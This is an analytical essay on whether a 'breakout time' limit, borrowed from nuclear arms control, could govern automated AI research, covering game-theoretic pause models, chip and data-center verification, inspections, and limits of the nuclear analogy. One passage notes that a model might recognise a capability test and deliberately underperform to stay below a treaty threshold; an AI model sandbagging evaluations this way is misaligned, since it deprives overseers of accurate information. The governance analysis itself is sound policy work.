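Each government would most like to cheat successfully, but prefers a joint pause to a race. If monitoring reveals a secret program in time, the other country restarts its own, and both end up in the race. On these values, cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely discovery reaches about 32%. As catch-up time falls, inspectors have less time to make the discovery, so monitoring has to become more intensive:

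minimum monitoring = 0.383 / response window

The monitoring level here is the average number of times per month that inspectors would discover an ongoing violation. A government will pay for more monitoring only while the pause is worth more to it than the race. In the main example, this limits monitoring to about 0.056 discoveries a month, which is enough only if the response window is at least 6.89 months. Catch-up time falls to that length at month 18.9. The table assumes that the leader can restart without delay.

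| | Start of the pause | Month 6 | Month 12 | Month 18 | Month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch-up time (months) | 12.00 | 10.25 | 8.61 | 7.10 | 5.74 |
| Minimum monitoring (discoveries a month) | 0.0319 | 0.0374 | 0.0445 | 0.0539 | 0.0667 |
| Value of the pause after paying for monitoring | 1.638 | 1.491 | 1.299 | 1.044 | 0.699 |
| Can cooperation hold? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

At month 24, inspectors could still deter cheating, but the necessary monitoring would cost more than either government gains from the pause. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation could hold through month 31.8, after which the calculation no longer applies because the 36-month pause would end before a cheater could catch up. If monitoring cost twice as much, cooperation could not begin at all. A two-month delay in restarting the leader's program would move the last date for cooperation from month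 18.9 to month 10.9. Compute doubling every three months instead of six would have the same effect.

Plan A's pause is supposed to last five years, so it would need much better terms than those in the main example. Gan suggests that both countries commit to equal safety research and verify it along with the pause. This would make the pause safer and therefore more valuable to both, and cooperation could hold through month 25.5. Governments could also demand faster detection as the pause goes on. Stopping the growth of research compute would be a more direct remedy, since that growth shortens catch-up time in the model.

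Closely matched rivals would have more trouble cooperating. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. No agreement could start at the original monitoring cost, but one could at half that cost. If the two countries were equally capable, a secret program would put the violator ahead at once, so an agreement could work only if a small lead was not decisive. If a lead became decisive only when it reached 12 months' worth of full-speed progress, cooperation could hold until month 12.4.

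Gan also simulates what happens if only the leader slows down. In one simulation, a rule slows the leader's development just enough to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling. The rule raises the overall probability of catastrophe from 80% to 97%, because it takes effect late, when AI is most dangerous, and lets the unrestrained follower catch up. Limiting research to 5% of compute throughout, with 25% for safety, lowers the probability to 41%. A late threshold applied in only one country could therefore increase the risk.

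These results assume that the danger ends when the first country finishes. If the follower continues and its AI remains dangerous, the probability is 99% with or without the risk ceiling, but 86% with the limit on research. Kokotajlo is more optimistic about starting with domestic rules. He argues that the United States should regulate first and then invite China to match its rules, because Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress.

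### How much depends on the assumptions

Gan describes the example's numbers as illustrative and says that no evidence guides the values that governments place on survival and control. Month 18.9 therefore follows from one set of inputs and is not a forecast of how long a treaty would last. Doubling the time from the Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI moves the date only to month 19.1. This offers limited reassurance because Gan kept the six-month lag, the 12-month catch-up time and the governments' values unchanged.

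The assumed risks matter more. In the game between the governments, the chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause and 40% if both race. But in the simulations based on the scenario from which Gan took the speed of AI progress, a race carries an 80% risk. At that risk, the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a violation by racing. The follower would know this, so no amount of monitoring would deter it. The leader's threat to race becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and cooperation can then hold until month 10.4. In a milder version of the scenario, where a race carries a 28% risk, the pause is worth less to both governments and cooperation can hold only through month 0.1.

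The model also counts a violation as successful as soon as the follower passes the paused leader. But in Gan's baseline, the leader still reaches top-expert-dominating AI first, at month 39.6, even if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out the entire 36-month pause. Once the follower is ahead, it has nobody to learn from, and its own research is only about 13% as fast as the leader's would be at the same level. The follower's breakout is therefore dangerous only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for instance in a cyberattack. A government that cared only about who finished first would have little reason to fear this follower, so the date of 18.9 months would not apply.

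The model does not predict that the two countries will cooperate, because both racing remains a possible outcome even where cooperation can hold. Gan leaves out false alarms, repeated renegotiation and the military secrets that inspections might expose. False alarms could make an agreement more fragile, while the prospect of renewing it could make governments more willing to comply.

The monitoring that Gan calls sufficient would also not prevent every breakout. At the start of the pause, inspectors would take about 31 months on average to discover a violation, but the follower needs only 12 months to catch up. A government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Gan's agreement is meant to make cheating not worth the risk, whereas the Iran deal and the September essay aim for enough time to stop a violator who has already decided to cheat. Reducing the chance of a successful breakout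 further would require more monitoring than the table shows, and the parties might sooner reach the limit of what they were willing to pay.

The finding that catch-up time shrinks requires only that compute for research keeps growing while the gap in capability stays the same, and that more compute makes research faster. It doesn't depend on the values assigned to governments or the exact starting figure. The September essay proposes tightening its limit when someone leaks a better method or releases a model that is too capable. On Gan's reasoning, a regulator would also have to tighten it without such a leak or release, unless the cap on chips prevents a violator from assembling more compute than it could have used when the pause began.

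## Could a breakout in AI research be detected in time?

Heinonen expected inspectors in Iran to notice an open violation within about two weeks. AI research has no inspectors yet, and specialists are still working out what inspectors could observe and which secrets companies and governments would have to disclose.

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors have to check both that the AI work a country declares follows the rules and that the country is not also doing work it hasn't declared. Undeclared work could take place in a hidden data center, or in a known one whose operator leaves the work out of its records.

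Five kinds of evidence could help with this, and they differ most in how much access inspectors would need.

| Evidence | What it would show | When | Could it start now? | Cost in secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and locations | How much compute a country has and who owns it | Before anyone uses the chips | Yes, with sales records and physical counts | Moderate: customers and sites |
| Large data centers and their power use | Where the large sites are and roughly how big they are | From construction onward | Yes | Low, since satellites need no access |
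| Records of training runs | Whether the chips did the work their operator declared | During a run or afterward | Mostly not without more research | High today, low if new technology works |
| Research activity inside companies | What staff and AI agents are working on | As it happens | Yes, if companies open their records | Very high |
| Reports from staff | Any violation an employee knows about | Whenever someone comes forward | Yes | Low if reports are narrow and confidential |

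### Chips and data centers

New chips are relatively easy to track because few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that one company makes all the most advanced lithography machines, three make the necessary memory, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips. Inspectors could follow each AI chip from the factory to a monitored data center. If that failed, governments could halt production.

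Chips already sold are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work by Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners but identified the sites of only about 15%. Epoch AI looked for large sites that it could confirm from public sources. Governments could do better with sales records and intelligence services, but the gap between the two figures shows that a chip's owner is much easier to identify than its location.

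Satellites reliably reveal large data centers, mainly by their cooling equipment, and can give early warning because large sites take a long time to build. They are much less reliable for small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect that, as dangerous work comes to require fewer chips, the search for hidden compute will be the first part of enforcement to fail. Monitoring known sites and tracking new chips should keep working for longer.

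In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) would rather track chips than search for secret data centers, partly because it is becoming easier to run several sites as one. Inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centers, counting the chips and installing cameras. Chips that report their own location would reduce the access inspectors need, but they would probably need better protection against tampering first.

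### Records of what the chips did

Counting chips does not show what they were used for. Operators could keep a register of every job, and inspectors could check that the declared jobs account for all the available computing time. Inspectors could test the register by rerunning a sample of the jobs or comparing its entries with measurements of power use and network traffic.

Rerunning a job exposes its code and data, so it would have to be done in a data center that both sides trust. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order". *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a method that would reveal less. The inspector would record timestamped digital fingerprints of all traffic into and out of a data center, and the operator would later have to show on request that the declared work matched them. This could expose undeclared work at a known site,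 but the method does not cover hidden ones.

Most of this technology is not ready. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified, but warned that monitoring devices in or around the chips could probably be circumvented until research makes substantial progress. IFP wrote in 2026 that, even by optimistic measures, barely 50 people worldwide were working on technical verification. It wants the US government and industry to set up shared test equipment and run a competition, funded by philanthropists, in which teams try to cheat on mock agreements undetected.

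Money is probably a smaller obstacle than time. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing the AI Futures Project's Plan A, say the initial verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion and each new data center would cost perhaps 0.1–1% more.

### What employees could report

Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs the method closest to ready, because they are simple and have precedents. It is unclear how effective the programs would be, since that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Scher and colleagues point out in their draft treaty that a data center needs researchers, hardware suppliers and air-conditioning technicians, so quite a few people might notice a violation. They would use international interviews mainly as spot checks, and they value whistleblowers for information that foreign inspectors could not get any other way.

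According to IFP, California's SB 53 could already protect employees who report automated research if they reasonably believe it creates a catastrophic danger or breaks the law. An employee who merely sees AI taking over more of the work each month might not qualify.

Automation may also make whistleblowers a weaker source of evidence. A secret project that relies on AI agents needs far fewer people than one that needs hundreds of researchers, so it has fewer potential whistleblowers. The agents would leave detailed logs, though these help only if inspectors can read them.

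### Lessons from nuclear inspections

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examined how well inspections had worked for agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons, agreements limiting American and Soviet or Russian forces, and bans on nuclear tests. The strongest inspection system for each kind of agreement had no known major failures. However, few countries are known to have attempted a serious violation under those systems, so this record is limited evidence that they work.

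Weaker inspection systems have missed secret nuclear work. Under the IAEA's standard agreements, inspectors concentrated on declared sites and did not find secret ones in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. Iraq ran part of its program in buildings next to declared facilities. Baker found that even under the additional protocol, the agency relied mainly on tips from national intelligence services to find suspicious sites. In its report for 2021, the agency was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with the protocol in force had undeclared nuclear activity.

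Baker was nevertheless cautiously optimistic about AI, provided that governments prepare. They would need secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing private data. They should also set up a limited inspection system early and expand it when they can, since the strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. Baker roughly estimated that the direct cost of inspecting AI chips would be similar to or lower than what states already accept for nuclear inspections. The IAEA had about $150 million for verification in 2022.

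Baker's argument is about training AI models on thousands of specialized chips. It gives less reason for optimism about verifying a limit on automated research, because inspectors would also have to determine whether people or AI systems were directing the work.

### Inspectors now, or hardware first?

Choussat and Khoja (2026) argue in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* that governments could monitor AI companies without new technology. The United States and China could send inspectors into each other's leading AI companies to walk around freely, question staff, and read internal messages, code, work logs and records of compute use. They say that much of the monitoring system already exists, because most AI companies record employees' screens and keystrokes and keep logs of experiments. Inspectors could use AI to search this material.

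Such access comes closer than any other method to observing automated research directly. Inspectors could examine the jobs that use the most compute. They could also enforce specific rules, such as a limit on how long AI agents work on their own or a ban on AI systems starting training runs without human approval.

The obvious drawback is that each country would see the other's trade secrets. Choussat and Khoja argue that these secrets are already leaking through staff who change jobs, published research and espionage. They also note that American and Russian inspectors once counted nuclear warheads at each other's bases.

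This precedent is weaker than it looks. Baker describes how the inspected side opened the front of a missile but put a soft cover over the warheads, so that inspectors could count them without learning their design. Inspectors at an AI company, however, would have to read the material the company wants to protect.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose using hardware to provide something like that cover. Data centers would contain monitoring devices, and a jointly verified data center would analyze the results without revealing secrets. Harack and colleagues judged that rules on data center computation could not be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, including that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work and that a treaty might have to cover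 it. A government could conceivably let foreign inspectors into a company, but it is much less likely to let them into an intelligence agency.

Scher and Thiergart take a position between these two and argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. IFP agrees that a deal made today would probably need intrusive measures, such as large-scale inspections or the closure of data centers. It worries that without better technology, a plan to pace AI development could end up pausing it, because inspectors could not tell dangerous work from useful work.

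Another drawback of open inspections is that they could shorten the response window under a breakout limit. In Gan's model, the trailing country gets most of its early progress by learning from the leader, so it could catch up sooner if its inspectors passed on what they read. Faster detection might still be worth the loss, especially if Choussat and Khoja are right that the secrets would leak anyway.

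Inspectors would probably be enough for an emergency deal between governments that feared the technology more than revealing secrets to inspectors. A lasting agreement that covered military work would need verification hardware. Choussat and Khoja partly accept this, since they expect inspections to allow time to develop more sophisticated methods.

### How much compute could stay undeclared?

Inspectors inside known companies would not see a project somewhere else. The AI Futures Project has estimated how much compute such a project might have under Plan A. In *Introducing Plan A*, the group estimates that governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centers that countries could declare.

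A comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes a more detailed estimate, which assumes that the United States carries out the plan competently and that China competently tries to divert chips, starting a year before the deal. China could then acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The group assigns an 80% probability to this range. The 98.5% figure leaves 1.5% unaccounted for, slightly above the top of the range, so the estimates are compatible.

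The largest figure in the range is 14 times the smallest, and the group says its members had different intuitions and remain substantially uncertain. Even a small hidden share could be a lot of compute. The median estimate was equivalent to 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, before allowing for the chance that someone would discover the project. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* put the world's stock at around 20 million H100 equivalents. The hidden share is small in Plan A partly because the scenario assumes the world will have far more chips by then. As the total grows, inspectors have to account for a larger percentage of it to keep the hidden amount below a fixed limit.

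The start date matters too. The post's author thinks hidden projects would be much more worrying if a deal began once AI could already do all the coding, but thought the prospects looked good if it began a year earlier. By the group's November forecasts, that year may already have started.

### Why research on permitted compute is harder to see

A company with a large, lawful data center could break a limit on automated research without buying more chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10–15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, for research, training and serving users combined. If a company with a tenth of the world's compute moved a seventh of it to forbidden research, it would match the compute of a hidden project at the top of the AI Futures Project's range. The forbidden research would also have the company's best models and experienced staff.

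If a developer switched its chips from serving customers to automated research, satellite images would show the same building and sales records would show the same chips. Even measurements inside the data center might not reveal the change, because the chips do much the same kind of computation when an AI agent writes code for an experiment as when it writes code for a customer. Scher and Thiergart consider even a large training run difficult to recognize from power use if a government is determined to hide it. To enforce a limit on automated research, inspectors would also need to know whether an experiment was meant to make models safer or more capable, and whether a person had chosen it.

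A company might also make the change gradually, letting its agents choose a few more experiments each month and reviewing fewer of their results, with no single step that looked like a breach. This would be the AI version of what Heinonen called a creep-out. Choussat and Khoja would have inspectors start with the largest jobs, which should catch a big training run but could miss an improvement from many small experiments.

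Governments could make such violations easier to detect by requiring a record of who proposed, approved and reviewed each experiment. A missing record would then itself be a violation. Baker notes that the IAEA can similarly report a state whose compliance it cannot verify, even without proof that the state diverted material, though it seems to do this only in serious cases.

### Has anyone published a detection time for AI?

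No one appears to have published a detection time for AI comparable to the IAEA's timeliness goals. In their summaries, Baker and colleagues, Harack and colleagues, and Scher and Thiergart discuss how ready the methods are, but not how soon inspectors using them would notice a violation. Gan calculates how often inspectors would have to discover violations to deter cheating, but does not show that they could discover them that often.

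The IAEA could tie its goals to a conversion time for each material, but forecasts for AI differ so much that they could justify almost any inspection schedule. An AI goal would also need a stated chance of success. According to Baker, the IAEA aims for at least a 90% chance of detecting diversion of the most sensitive material from declared sites. Some critics think its intervals are out of date because modern centrifuges work faster than those of the 1970s. Goals for AI would probably need revising far more often.

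The proposed FRONTIER Act would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, including those involving models used only inside the company. That would help after an event like the break-in at Hugging Face, which IFP says neither California's nor New York's law required OpenAI to disclose. But developers would not have to report a steady increase in automation under this rule, because it involves no such incident.

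Outsiders currently learn late that the pace of research has changed. OpenAI's pretraining loss had been falling faster for about nine months before the company published the figures, and Anthropic's models had been improving faster for about a year before METR's assessment. Neither company was breaking a limit or was required to publish these figures, so inspectors with legal powers could presumably find out much sooner.

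Inspectors would still need time to interpret what they found. METR's team spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic with the company's cooperation, yet ended with a wide range of estimates. Permanent inspectors should be faster because they would already know the company's records. But in Gan's scenario, AI takes only about three months to cover the second half of the distance from full coding automation to outperforming the top experts. If inspectors began an eleven-week investigation at the halfway point, governments would have about two weeks left to respond.

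## Where does the nuclear analogy hold, and where does it break?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the analogy usually point out that AI is software with uses almost everywhere, that private companies develop it, and that governments disagree about its dangers, whereas Hiroshima left little doubt about the bomb. Hatz accepts these differences but finds that much of the research does not depend on a close resemblance. Some works borrow concepts for thinking about rivalry, and others treat a nuclear failure as a warning. Hatz also repeats a caution from two reviewed authors that the early nuclear age is a single case. The same caution applies to breakout time, because most experience with it comes from one agreement with one country.

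Breakout time is a concept borrowed from nuclear policy, so by Hatz's standard it could help people think about AI even if the two technologies had little else in common. A policy threshold based on breakout time needs a closer match between them, because someone has to measure the starting point, estimate the speed, define the end point and act before a violator reaches it.

### Chips and uranium

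The analogy holds best for the physical inputs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares the two production processes. Mills turn uranium ore into a concentrate called yellowcake, which a plant enriches to a low or high level. Similarly, manufacturers turn raw materials into chips, which a developer uses to train a model with low or high capabilities. Both processes are long, difficult and expensive, and inspectors could monitor each at several points.

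The parts do not correspond exactly. Sastry and colleagues point out that chips do the work rather than being the material transformed, so a chip is more like a centrifuge and a data center more like an enrichment plant. They also note that nonproliferation policy concentrates on enrichment capacity because it largely determines breakout time. Although they do not extend the analogy this far, a trained model then corresponds to Iran's enriched uranium, because it stores work that a violator would not have to repeat.

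Chips should be easier to control than nuclear equipment in one respect, because some steps in their production depend on a single company. By comparison, Sastry and colleagues cite a count of 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use goods covered by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose member countries coordinate their export controls. But chips give off no radiation, so customs officers and inspectors cannot detect them the way they detect uranium.

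AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, disputes even this part of the comparison. They describe the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that others can't get elsewhere. They think chips don't meet this condition. They cite reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips to China, expect that Chinese manufacturers could eventually match the leaders, and note that better algorithms can make up for weaker hardware.

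But a breakout limit requires that a violator would need a long time to get enough chips, not that chips be controlled permanently, and Horowitz and Kahn accept that export controls delay competitors for some time. Their objection, though strong against a plan to keep advanced AI out of a country permanently, is weaker against a plan to keep a dangerous system a year or two away.

### What has changed since 2024

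Chip production is still concentrated, and *The Closing Window* (Barnett, August 2026) found that relatively few large data centers still held the vast majority of the world's AI computing power. Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, worries more about the absolute number of chips in smaller countries, which is growing rapidly.

Large facilities have also become less essential. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Researchers have found ways to spread one training run over several sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites research in which large-scale training needed only about a hundredth of the usual connection capacity. It is unclear whether such methods can keep up with the frontier. If they can, large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade.

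The most important change for a breakout clock is that models now do much of the coding and experimental work in AI research. The 2024 comparison likened training to enrichment, since training was the step that needed the most chips. A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, Barnett notes, but only a few to run, and a model that could automate AI research could produce rapid algorithmic progress just by running. A limit on training therefore covers less of the path to a dangerous system than it did in 2024, and inspectors would also have to watch how developers use the models they already have.

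### An end point without agreement

Breakout estimates for Iran usually use 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as the endpoint. For AI, the endpoint might be full automation of research, superintelligence or the ability to help with a biological attack. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the two cases differ because a country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and even an old, crude one changes how other countries treat its owner. AI becomes more valuable gradually, so no single improvement matters as much. They allow that superintelligence might be an exception but call it ambiguous and unproven.

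The nuclear end point is arguably a convention too. The IAEA and the US Department of Energy set it at different amounts of plutonium, and Albright's institute has estimated Iran's breakout time to both 60% and 90% enrichment. Negotiators of an AI agreement could also choose a threshold that both sides can check. For example, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes an agreement that would require models to score below a set level on tests of AI research ability and would limit programming code to 5% of their training data.

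That would settle what counts as a violation, but perhaps not what is dangerous. The two official figures for plutonium differ by a factor of two, but more material clearly brings a state closer to a bomb. An AI model, by contrast, could score below the limit and still be dangerous, because the test measured the wrong skills or because the model recognized the test and deliberately underperformed. The agreed limit might then provide little protection.

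It would also be hard to tell when a rival had reached the end point. According to the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy, the United States learned of the Soviet Union's first nuclear test from radioactive particles that weather aircraft collected on paper filters in the days and weeks afterward. Even then, some senior officials did not believe that the American monopoly was over. The first superintelligent system would probably leave no such trace. This is less of a problem for a breakout limit, because the limit is supposed to produce a warning long before the end point, so inspectors mainly need to notice the start.

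Barnett raises a harder problem. Before developers train a model, nobody knows what it will be able to do. Nor does anyone know how to measure whether a model could set off dangerous development by itself. Governments may discover where the point of no return was only after someone has passed it, so Barnett recommends acting early. For breakout time, this would mean setting the end point well short of the capability people fear and accepting that its exact position is arbitrary.

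### Progress that speeds itself up

A better AI model may help its developers build a still better one, whereas producing a kilogram of enriched uranium does not help a plant produce the next. But progress toward weapons-grade uranium is also uneven, because most of the enrichment work comes early and the final stretch is fast. A breakout limit can still work under these conditions if the parties know how fast the final stretch is.

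For uranium, the work remaining at each enrichment level is known because physics determines it. For AI, forecasters disagree about whether better software can keep speeding up research on a fixed stock of chips. This uncertainty is a bigger problem for a breakout limit than the acceleration itself. Governments can add a safety margin, but the same uncertainty makes it hard to decide how large it should be.

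Breakout time can also shrink during a pause like the one Gan models, in which the follower's stock of chips keeps growing. Gan does not compare this with Iran, but the nuclear equivalent would be a deal that capped Iran's uranium stock while letting it add centrifuges. The 2015 deal capped both. An AI agreement could cap both chips and capabilities, though better training methods would be harder to stop.

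### Copies and ideas

Iran gave up most of its enriched uranium under the 2015 deal, and inspectors could weigh what was left. A company that deletes a model has no comparable way to prove that it has done so. According to Barnett, the weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, and ordinary training leaves many copies on different machines. Even if the company were honest, other governments could not be sure that every copy was gone. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. Until someone solves it, a regulator that orders companies to destroy their newest models should probably calculate breakout time as if a copy had survived.

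Sastry and colleagues identified the release of weights as a significant limit to their nuclear comparison. Knowing how to design a nuclear weapon has often not been enough to produce one, but someone with released weights and moderate expertise can skip the expensive training and use the model immediately.

A stolen model still needs chips to run on, and how many depends on what the thief wants to do. A few copies on a small cluster might be enough to help plan an attack. To overtake a leading AI company, a thief would probably need to run a great many automated researchers and their experiments. Neither Barnett nor Sastry and colleagues separate these two cases in quite this way, but the difference means that copying undermines a limit on automated research less than it undermines a limit meant to keep dangerous models away from terrorists, at least while research experiments need a lot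 of compute.

Ideas are even easier to copy than weights, but governments have tried to contain them before. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites the US Atomic Energy Act, under which information about nuclear weapon design is secret by default, or "born secret". The paper proposes securing the algorithms and data that AI research organizations have today.

The history of nuclear secrecy is not very encouraging. According to Hatz, the philosopher Toby Ord found that Soviet spies undermined the security of the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs. Ord concluded that even with equally strict security, key ideas about AI would leak and rival teams would stay close behind. Two other authors in Hatz's review warn that secrecy can damage the trust that cooperation requires.

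Even imperfect secrecy could delay a follower somewhat. In Gan's model, a follower that learns from the leader at half the usual rate needs 14.9 months to catch up instead of 12. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter, which roughly represents chip restrictions, raises the 12 months to 13.5. These delays are modest, and Gan does not consider the drawbacks of the measures.

Barnett also rates how hard it would be for governments to recover from different losses of control.

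| Development | Could governments reverse it? |
|---|---|
| Operators learn to defeat the monitoring of their chips | Yes |
| Governments lose track of existing or newly made chips | With difficulty |
| Developers learn to train dangerous models across many small sites | With difficulty |
| Researchers find much more efficient training methods | Almost impossible |
| A developer trains or releases a catastrophically dangerous model | Almost impossible |

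The knowledge Iran's engineers gained from running newer centrifuges was also hard to reverse. But most of it stayed inside Iran's nuclear program, while a published training method is available to every AI developer at once.

### Drawing a line through lawful work

Nuclear breakout time starts when a state decides to break a rule, but an AI company usually breaks no rule by automating more of its research. The coding agents that speed up its research are also products it sells.

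Iran's enrichment program, like AI research, was not forbidden as a whole. The 2015 deal allowed Iran to enrich uranium to 3.67%, and going to 4.5% was a violation only because the negotiators had set that limit. A law or treaty could set a limit on AI research too, for instance by requiring human approval for every large training run. Crossing that limit would then be a violation, and breakout time could be measured from it.

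Critics can answer that inspectors would have trouble policing such a line. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its civilian and military uses are so similar and so widespread that inspectors could not check compliance without learning economic or military secrets. They think states accepted nuclear inspections because nuclear technology has a narrow range of uses, so inspectors at a power plant learned little about a country's conventional forces. Inspectors of AI models would probably need to see algorithms, training data and plans for using the models.

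Governments could reduce this problem by inspecting only a small part of the industry. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, thinks an international structure like the nuclear one may suit AI that poses serious risks, takes substantial resources and relies on physical assets that inspectors can monitor. Governance like the internet's might suit low-risk AI better. A limit on automated research at the few largest developers would fit the nuclear model fairly well, though it would not protect their trade secrets from inspectors.

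Barnett mentions a cruder last resort. If countries did not trust the monitoring, they could switch off or disconnect their chips and let rival inspectors confirm that the hardware had no power. The inspectors would learn little beyond how many chips there were and where, but no one could use those chips, even for harmless work.

Vaynman and Volpe would rather have a cartel of leading states and companies set standards that keep military AI visibly different from civilian AI. That might help with weapons, but it would do little about automated research, because a breakout at a commercial laboratory could consist entirely of civilian work.

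### Limits on the leaders themselves

In 2015 Iran had no nuclear weapon, and it was negotiating with a group that included all five permanent members of the UN Security Council. The leading AI developers, by contrast, already have the chips, models and staff that a breakout would require. Any serious agreement would also have to bind the United States and China, and no stronger group of countries could impose it on them.

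Everyone else would reject an agreement that simply preserved the leaders' advantage. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that states without nuclear weapons have consistently contested an arrangement in which the five permanent members of the UN Security Council keep theirs and prohibit others from acquiring them. Hatz cites a similar judgment that the Soviet Union rejected the 1946 Baruch Plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent.

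Treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union are a better precedent here than the Iran deal. START and the INF Treaty show that powerful rivals can accept limits and let each other's inspectors in. But AI companies are currently more like Iran in 2022, which had no weapon but a very short breakout time, than like nuclear powers. As far as anyone knows, they do not yet have the system that people fear.

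The American and Soviet treaties could tolerate some cheating. Scher and colleagues want their draft treaty on AI to be stricter than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because they believe that a breakout to superintelligence "cannot be allowed to happen even once". People generally credit the Non-Proliferation Treaty with limiting the number of nuclear states, although India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have acquired the bomb. If Scher and colleagues are right, an AI agreement would need to bind equally powerful states, as START did, while tolerating even less cheating than the Iran deal, a combination that perhaps no nuclear agreement has required.

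### Who would act on a warning?

Inspectors in Iran reported to governments that wanted to stop an Iranian bomb and could use sanctions and air strikes to do so. For AI, a warning of breakout might go to a rival state, a regulator or the company itself.

A rival state would have the strongest motive to act, but its options are dangerous. In Gan's model, it responds to a violation by restarting its own AI program, which leads to a race. It might also turn to sabotage. Hatz describes a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which the threat of attacks on critical AI infrastructure would deter any country from trying to dominate the others.

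Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, whether or not they are right. An estimate that a rival was three months from a decisive lead could therefore provoke an attack even if it was wrong. Such an attack may be hard to deter, because a state that expects its sabotage or cyberattack to stay hidden has less reason to fear retaliation.

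In another chapter, James Fearon argues that advanced AI will neither let a country reliably destroy a well-prepared opponent's nuclear forces in a first strike nor give it a perfect defense against them. If he is right, a nuclear-armed state that fell behind in AI could still deter an invasion, so it would not need to attack at the first warning. But this would restrain its leaders only if they believed, when the warning came, that their deterrent would hold.

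The UN Security Council would probably be of little use against the United States or China, the two leading AI powers, because both have a veto. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) points out that states with a veto can shield themselves and their allies from sanctions. Snapback got around the veto in Iran's case, but the permanent members had agreed in advance to give up their veto over another country's program. They would be much less likely to give it up over their own.

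A national regulator could act sooner, since it would not have to persuade other governments first. Barnett suggests that governments could require AI companies to report on their models' capabilities and station inspectors permanently at the companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power plants. The main weakness is that a government might ignore a warning about its own leading company for fear that a foreign competitor would catch up.

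An AI company would usually be the first to know that it was nearing breakout. Nobody expected Iran to stop itself after a breakout warning, because breaking out would have been its own decision. An AI company could drift toward the end point without deciding to, as its agents take over more of the work, and its managers might welcome a reason to slow down. OpenAI partially paused in August 2026, for example, but it set its own terms and its competitors were free to continue. A warning would be more useful if it went to the company and a regulator simultaneously, so the company could stop immediately and the regulator could check that it had.
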